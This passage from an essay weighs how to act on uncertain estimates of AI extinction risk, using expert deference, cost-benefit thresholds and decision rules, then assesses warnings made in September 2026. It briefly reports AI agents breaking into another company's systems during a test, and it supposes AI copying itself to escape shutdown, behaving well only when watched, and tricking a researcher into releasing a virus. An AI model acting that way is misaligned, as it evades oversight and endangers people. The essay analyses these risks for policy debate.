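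Laypeople can follow some of the arguments. In Field's survey, 35 per cent of respondents agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly. A layperson can see that this might not work if a system had copied itself onto computers all over the world, though they would need an expert to tell them whether a system could do that.

Philosophers have argued about a simpler version of the problem. David Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, because neither has any special reason to trust their own sum. Others, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that it matters who did the sum correctly, since that person has the better reasons. But having good reasons can feel exactly the same as only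 seeming to have them.

A layperson who disagrees with AI researchers is usually worse informed than they are, and so has more reason to revise their view than Christensen's friends do. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and moves halfway towards the AI Impacts median of 10 per cent, using the geometric mean of odds. Their estimate rises to about 1 per cent. If they think the researchers know little more about extinction than they do themselves, they might move only a quarter of the way, to about 0.3 per cent. Deference can also lower an estimate. A reader who starts at 90 per cent and moves halfway ends up at 50 per cent.

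Readers should also consider whom to defer to. Fisher and Severini want a broader definition of expertise in this debate, because so much of it depends on beliefs about history and society. If they are right, a reader who moves towards the views of machine-learning researchers should also listen to historians and economists who study how technologies spread.

Hinton himself takes other people's opinions into account. Yudkowsky and Soares report that his independent assessment of the risk is above 50 per cent, although he usually says 10 to 20 per cent in public. He has explained the difference by saying that other people he knows think the risk is lower. The midpoint in log odds between 50 per cent and the tournament experts' 3 per cent is about 15 per cent, which happens to be the middle of his public range.

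It is reasonable for one expert to adjust a risk estimate toward colleagues' views, but it causes trouble when everyone does it. If Hinton lowers his estimate because his colleagues are calmer, and they raise theirs because he is worried, their published estimates will look closer together than their own reasoning would justify. Averaging those estimates will then count some opinions twice, as happens when several warnings rely on one source. Surveys could reduce the problem by asking each expert for two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that accounts for other people's views, and averaging only the first kind.

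## How much preparation does uncertainty justify?

Someone with a rough estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe still has to decide what to do about it. A 1 per cent chance of everyone dying would clearly justify a safety test that costs a million dollars. Whether it justifies closing an industry depends on what people would lose from the closure and how much of the danger would remain.

### When a measure is worth its cost

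Suppose a measure costs C and would remove a share r of a possible loss L. If the loss has probability p, the measure saves p × r × L on average, and it is worth taking if that is more than C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives a threshold for the probability:

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a $50 billion programme of research and testing would remove 1 per cent of the danger (r), and the loss (L) would be $1,100 trillion, roughly ten years of world output. Then r × L is $11 trillion, and the programme is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.45 per cent. The rule doesn't require an exact probability. An expert who doesn't know whether the risk is 2 per cent or 20 per cent can still support the programme, because both figures are well above the threshold.

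The other numbers are also open to dispute. The American judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion by pricing six billion lives at $50,000 each and doubling the total to allow for future generations. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about particle accelerators that might destroy the Earth, argues that $35,000 a life would have been just as defensible, and that workers seem to value their own lives at around $5 million. At that value, today's eight billion lives come to $40,000 trillion, and the threshold for the programme falls to about 0.01 per cent.

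People argue less about r, the share of the danger that the programme removes, though it matters just as much. If r is only a hundredth of 1 per cent, the threshold rises to 45 per cent. A person can therefore believe that AI is very dangerous and still oppose a particular measure because they think it wouldn't help.

### What discounting does

A listener who mostly distrusts the people who warn about AI may still put the risk above the threshold of 0.45 per cent. Suppose the listener gives 90 per cent of the weight to a calm view, which puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent to the warners, who put it at 10 per cent. The weighted average is 0.09 plus 1, or 1.09 per cent, which is more than twice the threshold. Nearly all of it comes from the warners' estimate. The average would fall below the threshold only if the listener gave the warners less than about 3.5 per cent of the weight.

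This calculation uses the arithmetic mean, which suits a choice between rival views of what AI is. A weighted geometric mean of the odds would give only about 0.16 per cent, and the programme would not be justified. The calculation also assumes that the warners' 10 per cent deserves some weight, and a person who finds no merit in their reasons needn't give it any. But mostly disbelieving the warners isn't enough to justify ignoring them.

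### What the economic estimates assume

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Starting mainly from Toby Ord's personal estimates, they put the chance that one of these will kill at least five billion people in the next decade at about 1.85 per cent. They think a package of measures costing the United States less than $400 billion would lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

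On average, that reduction would save about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes a cost-benefit test even though they leave out any benefits to foreigners and future generations.

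Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points from 1.85 per cent removes about 5 per cent of it, so on these cautious assumptions the package pays for itself only if the risk for the decade is above about 1.1 per cent. On the assumptions they think more reasonable, the benefits are over twenty times the costs and the threshold drops to about 0.09 per cent. But only about $10 billion of the money would go to AI and most would go to preventing pandemics, so the calculation supports spending on vaccines and laboratory safety more than on AI research.

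In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk, half of which could be removed by spending, and assumes that spending a year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for a decade.

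That enormous sum depends on guesses about how well the spending would reduce the risk. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Spending stops being worthwhile when the danger is small and hard to reduce. With his other figures unchanged, that happens below a risk of about a third of 1 per cent, by his approximation. The share of runs that gave zero depends on the ranges he chose, so it doesn't mean there is a one in three chance that spending is pointless.

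*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner should give up at least a tenth of all consumption each year to avoid even a 1 per cent risk, and concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety. But it compares a risky future with one in which a good outcome is certain, so in effect it sets r at 100 per cent, which no available measure achieves. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* is more careful, and finds that even the fairly low forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply high spending if there are cost-effective ways to reduce the risk.

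### When uncertainty makes the expected damage worse

So far, uncertainty has only made the sums harder. In some cases it also increases the expected loss.

Suppose the damage from global warming rises with the square of the temperature increase. If the world will certainly warm by 3 degrees, the damage is 9 units. If it is equally likely to warm by 1 degree or 5, the average warming is still 3 degrees, but the average damage is 13 units, halfway between 1 and 25. The average is higher because 5 degrees of warming does 16 units more damage than 3 degrees, while 1 degree does only 8 units less. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which applies whenever the damage is convex, meaning that each extra degree does more harm than the one before.

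In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) simulated how uncertainty about the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide affects expected damage. They kept average warming at 3 degrees and raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5. The chance of more than 5 degrees rose from 0.06 to 14.5 per cent. The chance of less than 2 degrees rose even more, from about 1 to 42.5 per cent, but average damage still increased from about 9.3 to 14.8 units.

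They also give an example about sea walls that doesn't depend on the shape of the damage curve. If engineers expect the sea to rise by half a metre, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, they have to raise the walls by about a metre to keep the risk of flooding the same. Raising them by only the expected half metre would increase that risk.

This result is harder to apply to AI than people who quote it may realise. It requires the average to stay the same while the spread grows, but learning that experts know less than they claimed may also shift someone's average in either direction. It also requires damage to keep accelerating, which it can't do beyond human extinction.

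For a single event that either happens or doesn't, the expected loss is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause (p × L). A listener who gives 90 per cent weight to a risk of 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent weight to a risk of 10 per cent therefore expects the same loss as someone who is sure the risk is 1.09 per cent. Lewandowsky and his colleagues extend their argument to disagreement among experts, and point out that more disagreement makes very high risks more likely. But it also makes very low risks more likely, so if the average stays fixed, the overall chance of disaster doesn't change.

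Convexity may matter more for harms short of extinction. If a system twice as capable could do four times as much damage, uncertainty about how capable systems will become raises the damage we should expect. But the benefits might also grow faster than capability.

The economist Martin Weitzman went further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considered distributions with "fat tails", in which the probability of ever more extreme outcomes shrinks only slowly. Hardly anyone has observed such extremes, so we can't use data to determine exactly how rare they are. His "dismal theorem" states that, under certain conditions, the expected loss has no upper limit unless the analyst sets a limit in advance on how bad a catastrophe can be. The expected loss then depends heavily on that limit. In one of his examples, people would give up about 83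 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. If extinction counted for a tenth as much in the same calculation, they would give up about a third.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem's conditions are limited and don't hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular model. In the original article, he had wondered whether people who took the theorem too literally would freeze all progress, and admitted that he didn't know how much more caution it called for. He insisted, however, that analysts should not set a probability to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, though he felt intuitively that climate change was more serious.

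### Who has to prove what

Huw Price tells the story of the engineers who warned about *Challenger* and draws a general rule from such cases: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He wants a slogan for this as memorable as "correlation is not causation", and suggests "big bang, low bar".

Price thinks this rule puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. Emergency rooms treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, and let some guilty people go to avoid punishing the innocent. Price argues that if AI might kill everyone, wrongly dismissing the danger is by far the worse mistake, so anyone who wants to dismiss it needs an extremely strong case. He is criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature*,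 and thinks the journal had nothing like the expertise to be so sure.

He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude limit on acceptable risk. At that probability, a measure that removed 1 per cent of the danger would be worth only about $1.1 million, far too little to justify the $50 billion programme. Price's rule correctly describes how the threshold changes as L increases, but it leaves out C and r. The rule can show that a danger deserves study, which is most of what he asks for, but we need the rest of the formula to tell whether the danger justifies a particular law.

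In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the burden of justification on governments that want to restrict AI. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think governments have to explain their reasons, especially when a policy hurts some people more than others. If a government bans the open release of AI models, for example, the people and companies who would have used those models lose access to them, and they can fairly ask for a better reason than a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the same standard to restrictions proposed because the risk was low.

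A worried person could apply the same principle to the companies building more powerful AI. These companies expose everyone else to whatever risk there is, and the belief that this risk is negligible is also controversial, so people who never agreed to take part can ask for a justification too. But almost everything people do puts others at some tiny risk, and nobody has to prove that a new bakery is safe from every conceivable disaster. We can't decide which complaint is stronger without some idea of how large the risk is, and assigning the burden of proof to either side doesn't give us one.

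The two principles conflict less than they appear to, because Price is mostly discussing whether to take a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly discussing whether to restrict people. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures fit that description well. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, even if nobody engineers a deadlier virus. Rules that require companies to report when their AI systems break into other people's computers have a similar justification, because such break-ins have already happened. Price and his opponents could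 support all these measures, but they would disagree about a ban on open models, for example, which has large drawbacks and could be justified only if the danger is real.

### Choosing without a reliable probability

The threshold comes from the rule of expected value, under which people weight each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the best average. Using the rule requires people to state their assumptions, but the answer can depend on details that have little to do with the danger. Lewandowsky and his colleagues note that $1 million of damage in 300 years is worth about $50,000 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, and less than 50 cents at 5 per cent. They also cite research finding that cost-benefit analysis would have blocked limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, although those limits probably saved many lives.

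Another rule, maximin, ignores probabilities. It tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to everything, it would be absurd, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defended it only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
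- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes have to be realistic, so an invented monster doesn't count.

We can fairly easily grant that extinction by AI would be unacceptable and that we have no reliable probabilities for it. Many people would dispute the condition that we care little about the gains we give up by being cautious. A patient with an incurable disease may care enormously about what AI could do for medicine. A reporting requirement meets this condition much more easily because it sacrifices almost none of the gains. Maximin also applies only if the cautious choice guarantees an acceptable outcome. A ban might fail, so its worst outcome is extinction too. If every option has the same worst outcome, maximin gives no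 reason to prefer one.

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for choosing policies without searching for one correct probability. Analysts test each policy against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. They can compare policies by regret, the difference between how well a policy does in a given future and how well the best policy for that future would have done.

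The table gives a made-up example, again with a loss of $1,100 trillion. A twenty-year ban costs $30 trillion and removes half the danger. A one-year pause costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the danger, but happens only if a test finds signs of danger. The test detects a real danger 80 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The table's figures are average total costs, including the losses that still occur.

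| Risk of catastrophe | Do nothing | Pause if the test finds danger | Twenty-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.11 trillion | $0.15 trillion | $30 trillion |
| 1% | $11 trillion | $10.2 trillion | $35.5 trillion |
| 10% | $110 trillion | $101 trillion | $85 trillion |
| Largest regret | $25 trillion | $16 trillion | $30 trillion |

The conditional pause is best only in the middle row, but it never falls as far short of the best policy as the alternatives can. That makes it a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which row is true. They would still have to decide which rows to include, though. Without the 10 per cent row, doing nothing looks almost as good as the pause, so the dispute about probabilities can return as a dispute about the rows.

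### Can these arguments justify anything?

In a story that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he promises more. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a sum large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In the same way, someone could defend any precaution against AI by claiming a larger possible loss.

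Price accepts that this objection to his rule is reasonable, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. But he thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. He is right that a 1 per cent risk isn't a Pascal's mugging, because people insure their houses against less likely fires. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is about how such estimates are made. A 1 per cent risk to billions of people could justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so they want to know that the estimate came from a good method.

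It helps to keep L bounded. Some people count the loss of everyone who might ever live, which makes extinction so bad that almost any sacrifice to prevent it could be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government that accepted this might build sealed underground colonies in case everyone else died, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for them. Voters would reject that. Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem in their own calculation by counting only what people alive today would pay for their own safety.

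It also helps to ask for a reason to believe in the danger, as Weitzman does when he compares climate change with genetically modified crops, since both can inspire frightening stories about tampering with nature. He thinks an altered crop is unlikely to overrun wild plants because evolution has already tried countless mutations. He knows of no similar reassurance about pumping carbon dioxide into the air this fast. We need evidence about AI itself, not the mugging story, to judge whether anything comparable protects us from it.

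The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to precaution for a different reason. Taken strictly, the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe, but stopping the activity may also cause serious harm. Lewandowsky and his colleagues mention nuclear power, which has risks of its own and may expand if countries cut their emissions. A strict principle would therefore forbid both the emissions and the cuts. In the case of AI, it would forbid building systems that might kill people as well as delaying systems that might cure them.

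Sunstein's objection defeats the strict version but not the threshold, because C can include the harm a precaution does. It also doesn't defeat Gardiner's version, which applies only when the cautious choice has an acceptable outcome. But people who say "better safe than sorry" about AI still have to explain why their proposal is the safe one.

### If standing still is impossible

Tyler Cowen thinks nobody has a safe proposal to offer. In his Marginal Revolution post calling for radical agnosticism, he imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground. Most living Americans have known only a period of relative safety without radical technological change, and in his view that period is ending whatever anyone decides about AI. He therefore thinks we should ask whether we will at least get something in return.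 If Americans wait, he expects them to face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation.

He is right that doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. Lewandowsky and his colleagues make the same point to argue for more caution about climate change, since a country that doesn't cut its emissions is choosing to add carbon dioxide to the air. The loss of a stable baseline therefore favours neither side, and it means we have to compare every option with the others.

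Cowen compares only two options, stasis and taking the plunge. Even if we have to proceed, we can do so faster or slower, with more or less testing. His claim that no international agreement is possible is also a political forecast, which is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism.

Delaying AI would also delay any medical benefits it brings. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually halve that number, a pause that postponed this by a year would lead to about 30 million more deaths. That is 0.37 per cent of everyone alive, so the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points to save as many living people as it would lose. If there is only a one in ten chance that AI would halve deaths, the required reduction falls to 0.037 percentage points. Jones reports a similar result from his earlier work, that fairly large risks can be worth taking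 if AI greatly reduces mortality. Faster economic growth is a weaker reason to take risks, since people who are already rich gain less from more consumption than from a longer life.

### If the remedy makes things worse

People who argue that ignorance justifies precaution often assume that the precaution will help at least a little. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption for restrictions on AI. A ban might, for instance, move the work into secret laboratories or leave powerful systems in a few hands. If r is negative, meaning the measure increases the risk, no probability of disaster would justify it, and the measure becomes a worse idea as the danger grows.

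More often, we don't know whether r is positive or negative. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a $50 billion measure would remove 5 per cent of the danger, and a 40 per cent chance that it would add 5 per cent. On average it would remove 1 per cent, so its threshold is the same 0.45 per cent as before. If the chances were even, its average effect would be zero and it would not be worth paying for. A small change of opinion about how companies and governments would react can therefore matter more than a large change in p(doom).

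The second part of *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* uses simulations to show that greater uncertainty makes efforts to limit warming more likely to miss their target, and concludes that countries should cut emissions more. That makes sense when everyone knows that cuts lower the temperature. With AI, people disagree about whether a policy would help or hurt, as well as by how much, so doing more of it might not be the right response.

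Aryeh Englander's objection to Narayanan and Kapoor applies here too, since people who know this little can't be sure that a restriction would do harm either. Such deep uncertainty favours measures that would fairly clearly help rather than harm, and measures that governments can drop if they backfire.

### From monitoring to bans

The table lists measures in rough order of cost. All the costs and effects are invented to illustrate the method, and the loss is again $1,100 trillion.

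| Measure | Cost | Share of danger removed | Worth taking if the risk is above | If the danger proves imaginary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $100 million | 0.1% | 0.009% | Easy to repeal, and useful for ordinary failures |
| Monitoring of the most capable systems | $200 million | 0.1% | 0.02% | Easy to stop |
| Independent evaluation before release | $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.04% | Some products arrived late |
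| Emergency plans | $10 billion | 1% | 0.09% | Some of the plans help in other emergencies |
| One-year pause | $1 trillion | 10% | 0.9% | A year of benefits came late |
| Twenty-year ban | $30 trillion | 50% | 5.5% | Many people died waiting for treatments |

On these invented figures, the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.38 per cent, and its AI experts, who put it at 3 per cent, should both support every measure down to emergency plans. Only the experts should support the pause. Neither group should support the ban, though someone who agreed with the median researcher's estimate of 10 per cent might.

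Cheap measures can go wrong. An evaluation that misses a danger may give false reassurance, and a government may abuse emergency powers. But most of these measures also produce information. Monitoring does little by itself to stop a disaster, and much of its value is in helping people decide whether to pay for more expensive measures.

A conditional pause uses that information. The unconditional pause in the table is worth taking only if the risk is above 0.9 per cent. If the pause depends on the test described earlier, which is sixteen times as likely to find signs of danger when the danger is real as when it isn't, the threshold falls to about 0.06 per cent. Even people who think the risk is very low could therefore agree in advance to stop if a good test found signs of danger. If the test detected only 20 per cent of real dangers, perhaps because a system behaved well whenever people were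 watching, the threshold would be about 0.23 per cent. The agreement would also have to specify which result triggers the pause, who judges it and what would end it. Otherwise, a company with a product to sell could easily decide that the condition had not been met.

The wish to keep choices reversible usually favours waiting and learning, but Weitzman noticed that both acting and waiting on climate change are partly irreversible. Countries can't quickly remove the carbon dioxide they have emitted, and they can't recover the money they spend on clean technology that turns out to be unnecessary. A government can repeal a ban on AI, although it can't bring back people whom a delayed treatment would have saved, whereas extinction would be permanent for everyone. This difference is a good reason to accept some extra losses from caution, but only if the caution makes extinction less likely.

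### Why success can look like a false alarm

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments spent about $300 billion worldwide on repairs, by one common estimate. When the day came, there were minor faults but no disaster, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

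The quiet night was almost no evidence for that conclusion. People should have expected a quiet night if there was no danger, but also if the danger was real and the repairs had a 95 per cent chance of preventing serious failures. Someone who had put the chance that the danger was real at 50 per cent would lower it only to about 49.

The programmers' tests provide better evidence. They could set a computer's clock forward, watch a program fail, then repair it and try again, and many of the faults they found were real. But countries that had apparently prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also got through the night without a disaster, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. Those countries may have relied less on old computers, or benefited from software that others had already repaired. Most likely the problem was real and some organisations overpaid to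 fix it.

There is no fixed date when everyone will find out whether the warnings about advanced AI were right, and nobody can observe today what a future system will do. If governments pay for testing and no catastrophe follows, worried people and sceptics will disagree about whether the testing worked or was a waste. Testers could help people judge by publishing their findings, including how often a system failed before and after its makers changed it.

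## The extinction warnings of September 2026, assessed step by step

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* reproduces a post in which he added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Fortune (2026) reported that the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight.

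Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he considers the extinction risk from present chatbots low but worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, agreed with Coxon and said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

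On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure on BBC Newsnight. Hinton said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, but that 10 per cent seemed not unreasonable to him. NDTV reported that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume 1 per cent. When Derbyshire checked that she had heard him correctly, he said "Yes".

### Deadlines, names and job titles

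Coxon set a deadline of the end of the decade but gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability with a later deadline of about September 2036. Within days, journalists had combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline to report a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2030. The columnist in The Irish Times reassured readers that humanity had an almost 90 per cent chance of still existing by then.

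If Hubinger's 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 per cent would fall in the first four. His reasoning implies less than that, because the systems he fears don't exist yet. The 2030 version therefore more than doubles the risk his estimate implies for those four years.

News reports changed other details too. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the Newsnight interview, credited Hubinger's figure to Coxon, whom it wrongly called a top safety researcher. In a PBS interview carried by TPT, a Wall Street Journal reporter changed Hubinger's "I personally think" to "we think", which made one man's estimate sound like a company's.

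Hinton's figure doesn't refer to a fixed event or period either. On Newsnight he was answering a question about the next decade. In October he gave 10 to 20 per cent for the next few decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). In a 2025 interview reported by Fortune, he gave the same 10 to 20 per cent as the chance that AI takes control, which some people might survive. Assessing the warnings requires keeping to one event, so the rest of this assessment uses Hubinger's, that AI kills everyone by September 2036.

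### What they reported and what they forecast

| Statement | Kind | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People at Anthropic fear extinction (Coxon, Marks) | Report | Anyone who surveyed the staff anonymously |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | Report | Outside evaluators with access to the company |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Coxon) | Report | Investigators, and OpenAI has confirmed it |
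| Things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027 (Coxon) | Forecast | Anyone, in 2028, if somebody first defines "out of control" |
| The chance of extinction within ten years is more than 10 per cent (Hubinger) | Forecast | Nobody |

Some statements mix the two kinds with interpretation. Coxon said that the agents had attacked other companies' systems "entirely of their own accord", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The agents did break in without being told to, but they were pursuing the goal of a test that people had set. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether that counts as acting of their own accord.

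Coxon also told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore mostly a judgement about where the race will lead.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the forecasts in a CNN article that Scripps News republished as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She said scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they take on the nature of religious arguments. Hubinger's figure fails her test because survival to 2036 would hardly count against it.

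But a forecast of extinction depends on smaller claims that specialists can examine, especially about how an AI would kill people. Khlaaf discussed one of these, pointing out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and that the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's only because somebody brought it in on a USB drive. Stuxnet shows that an attacker needs a person's help to cross such a gap, and that an attacker can get it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a superintelligent system getting this kind of help by tricking a researcher into making and releasing a virus.

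Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks Larsen makes this sound too easy. He compared making a pathogen to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece collapses the whole model. He also said that designs for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet laws and controls on supplies keep the weapons rare. The physician Vinay Prasad raised a different difficulty in *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all*. He noted that a virus meant to kill everyone would have to stay deadly as it spread, although natural selection may favour milder and more transmissible variants, as it did with Omicron.

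Nate Soares thinks such details are beside the point, because a superintelligence would find methods that people can't imagine. Xing calls this "handwaving". Xing has the stronger argument about legislation, since lawmakers need to know which laboratories or suppliers a rule should cover. Soares's point still deserves some weight in a reader's estimate of the risk, because there could be a fourth route even if the three known ones are difficult. But nobody can test a claim about unimaginable methods, so it shouldn't raise the estimate by much.

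Coxon has admitted that "unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," as quoted in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

### What an insider could know

Philip Ball, a science writer, was dismayed by how little people asked about the source of the warnings. In his essay for Prospect, he says the public assumed that the people making the technology know best, though Coxon was a junior researcher. The summary of another article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), goes further, saying that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

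The three men offered different kinds of evidence. Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", but he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and working on pretraining doesn't teach someone how a virus spreads. Hubinger is in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence, so his admission that it doesn't is probably the most informative statement in the episode. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, offered a distinguished scientist's judgement but no inside information about a company.

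None of the people who gave these warnings could have observed the probability of extinction. Even an insider who knows that progress is faster than outsiders realise has to guess about biology and governments to arrive at a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Ball is right to that extent, but someone who predicts the future poorly may still be the only person able to report what happens in a laboratory. His claim that insiders are less reliable would also count against some of the sceptics. Khlaaf used to work at OpenAI, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi", sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council.

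Emily Bender's complaint about who counts as an expert suggests a better remedy than ignoring insiders. She wants many different kinds of expertise, and a comment in the CNN article shows why. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, said that "precious few" AI people know anything about nuclear weapons.

Bender's own verdict is harder to accept. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote their earlier judgement that the evidence for doomsday scenarios is thin, "even nonexistent". If they mean direct evidence that AI will kill everyone, they are right. But the break-ins of 2026 are evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, which is one step in most of those scenarios. Even if chatbots repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them, as Bender is known for arguing, a system doesn't have to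 understand anything in her sense to break into a computer.

### Record, motive and independence

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger has a well-known forecasting record to score. Hinton has a mixed one, as his prediction about radiologists showed. He told Newsnight that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). Someone who keeps revising a forecast in the same direction has either met a run of surprises or been slow to react to the earlier ones. Most forecasters underestimated AI's progress in these years, so his revisions are understandable, but they are evidence about how fast AI is advancing and provide very little evidence about whether it will kill people.

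Many people suspected a commercial motive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger's post was widely seen as either a blunder or "fear marketing", because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. In November, El Español asked Bender whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026). She said yes, arguing that tales of doom and of utopia both encourage customers to buy. According to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, the investor Michael Burry suggested that either the companies want to raise their valuations before they go public, or progress has slowed and they need an excuse.

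These theories fit the companies better than they fit Coxon. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its valuation (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Big Technology's newsletter article *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings are terrible marketing because they encourage politicians to demand pauses that would cost the companies dearly. It grants that speaking out can help a whistleblower's career, which is a reason for some caution about Coxon. But a company that wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to have its head of alignment science announce that it has no plan.

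Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton are probably all sincere. Prasad, who rejects their conclusion, has "no doubt" that they are, but he also remembers sincere experts promising that by 2015 doctors would use genomics to choose each patient's blood pressure pill. As with earlier resignations, leaving a job at a personal sacrifice shows that the speaker isn't lying, but the speaker may still be wrong.

The four warnings are also less independent than they look, and together they count as closer to one warning than to four. Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, and all three had worked at the same company. Their agreement confirms Coxon's account of the mood at Anthropic but adds little evidence about the danger. Hinton heard the 10 per cent figure from Derbyshire before he endorsed it, though he had given similar estimates for years. Employees who aren't worried had less reason to post, and their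 posts would not have reached 100 million people.

The warning was also familiar to some readers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Anyone who had taken that estimate into account should not count it again because a junior colleague said something similar.

### Two readers and two ratios

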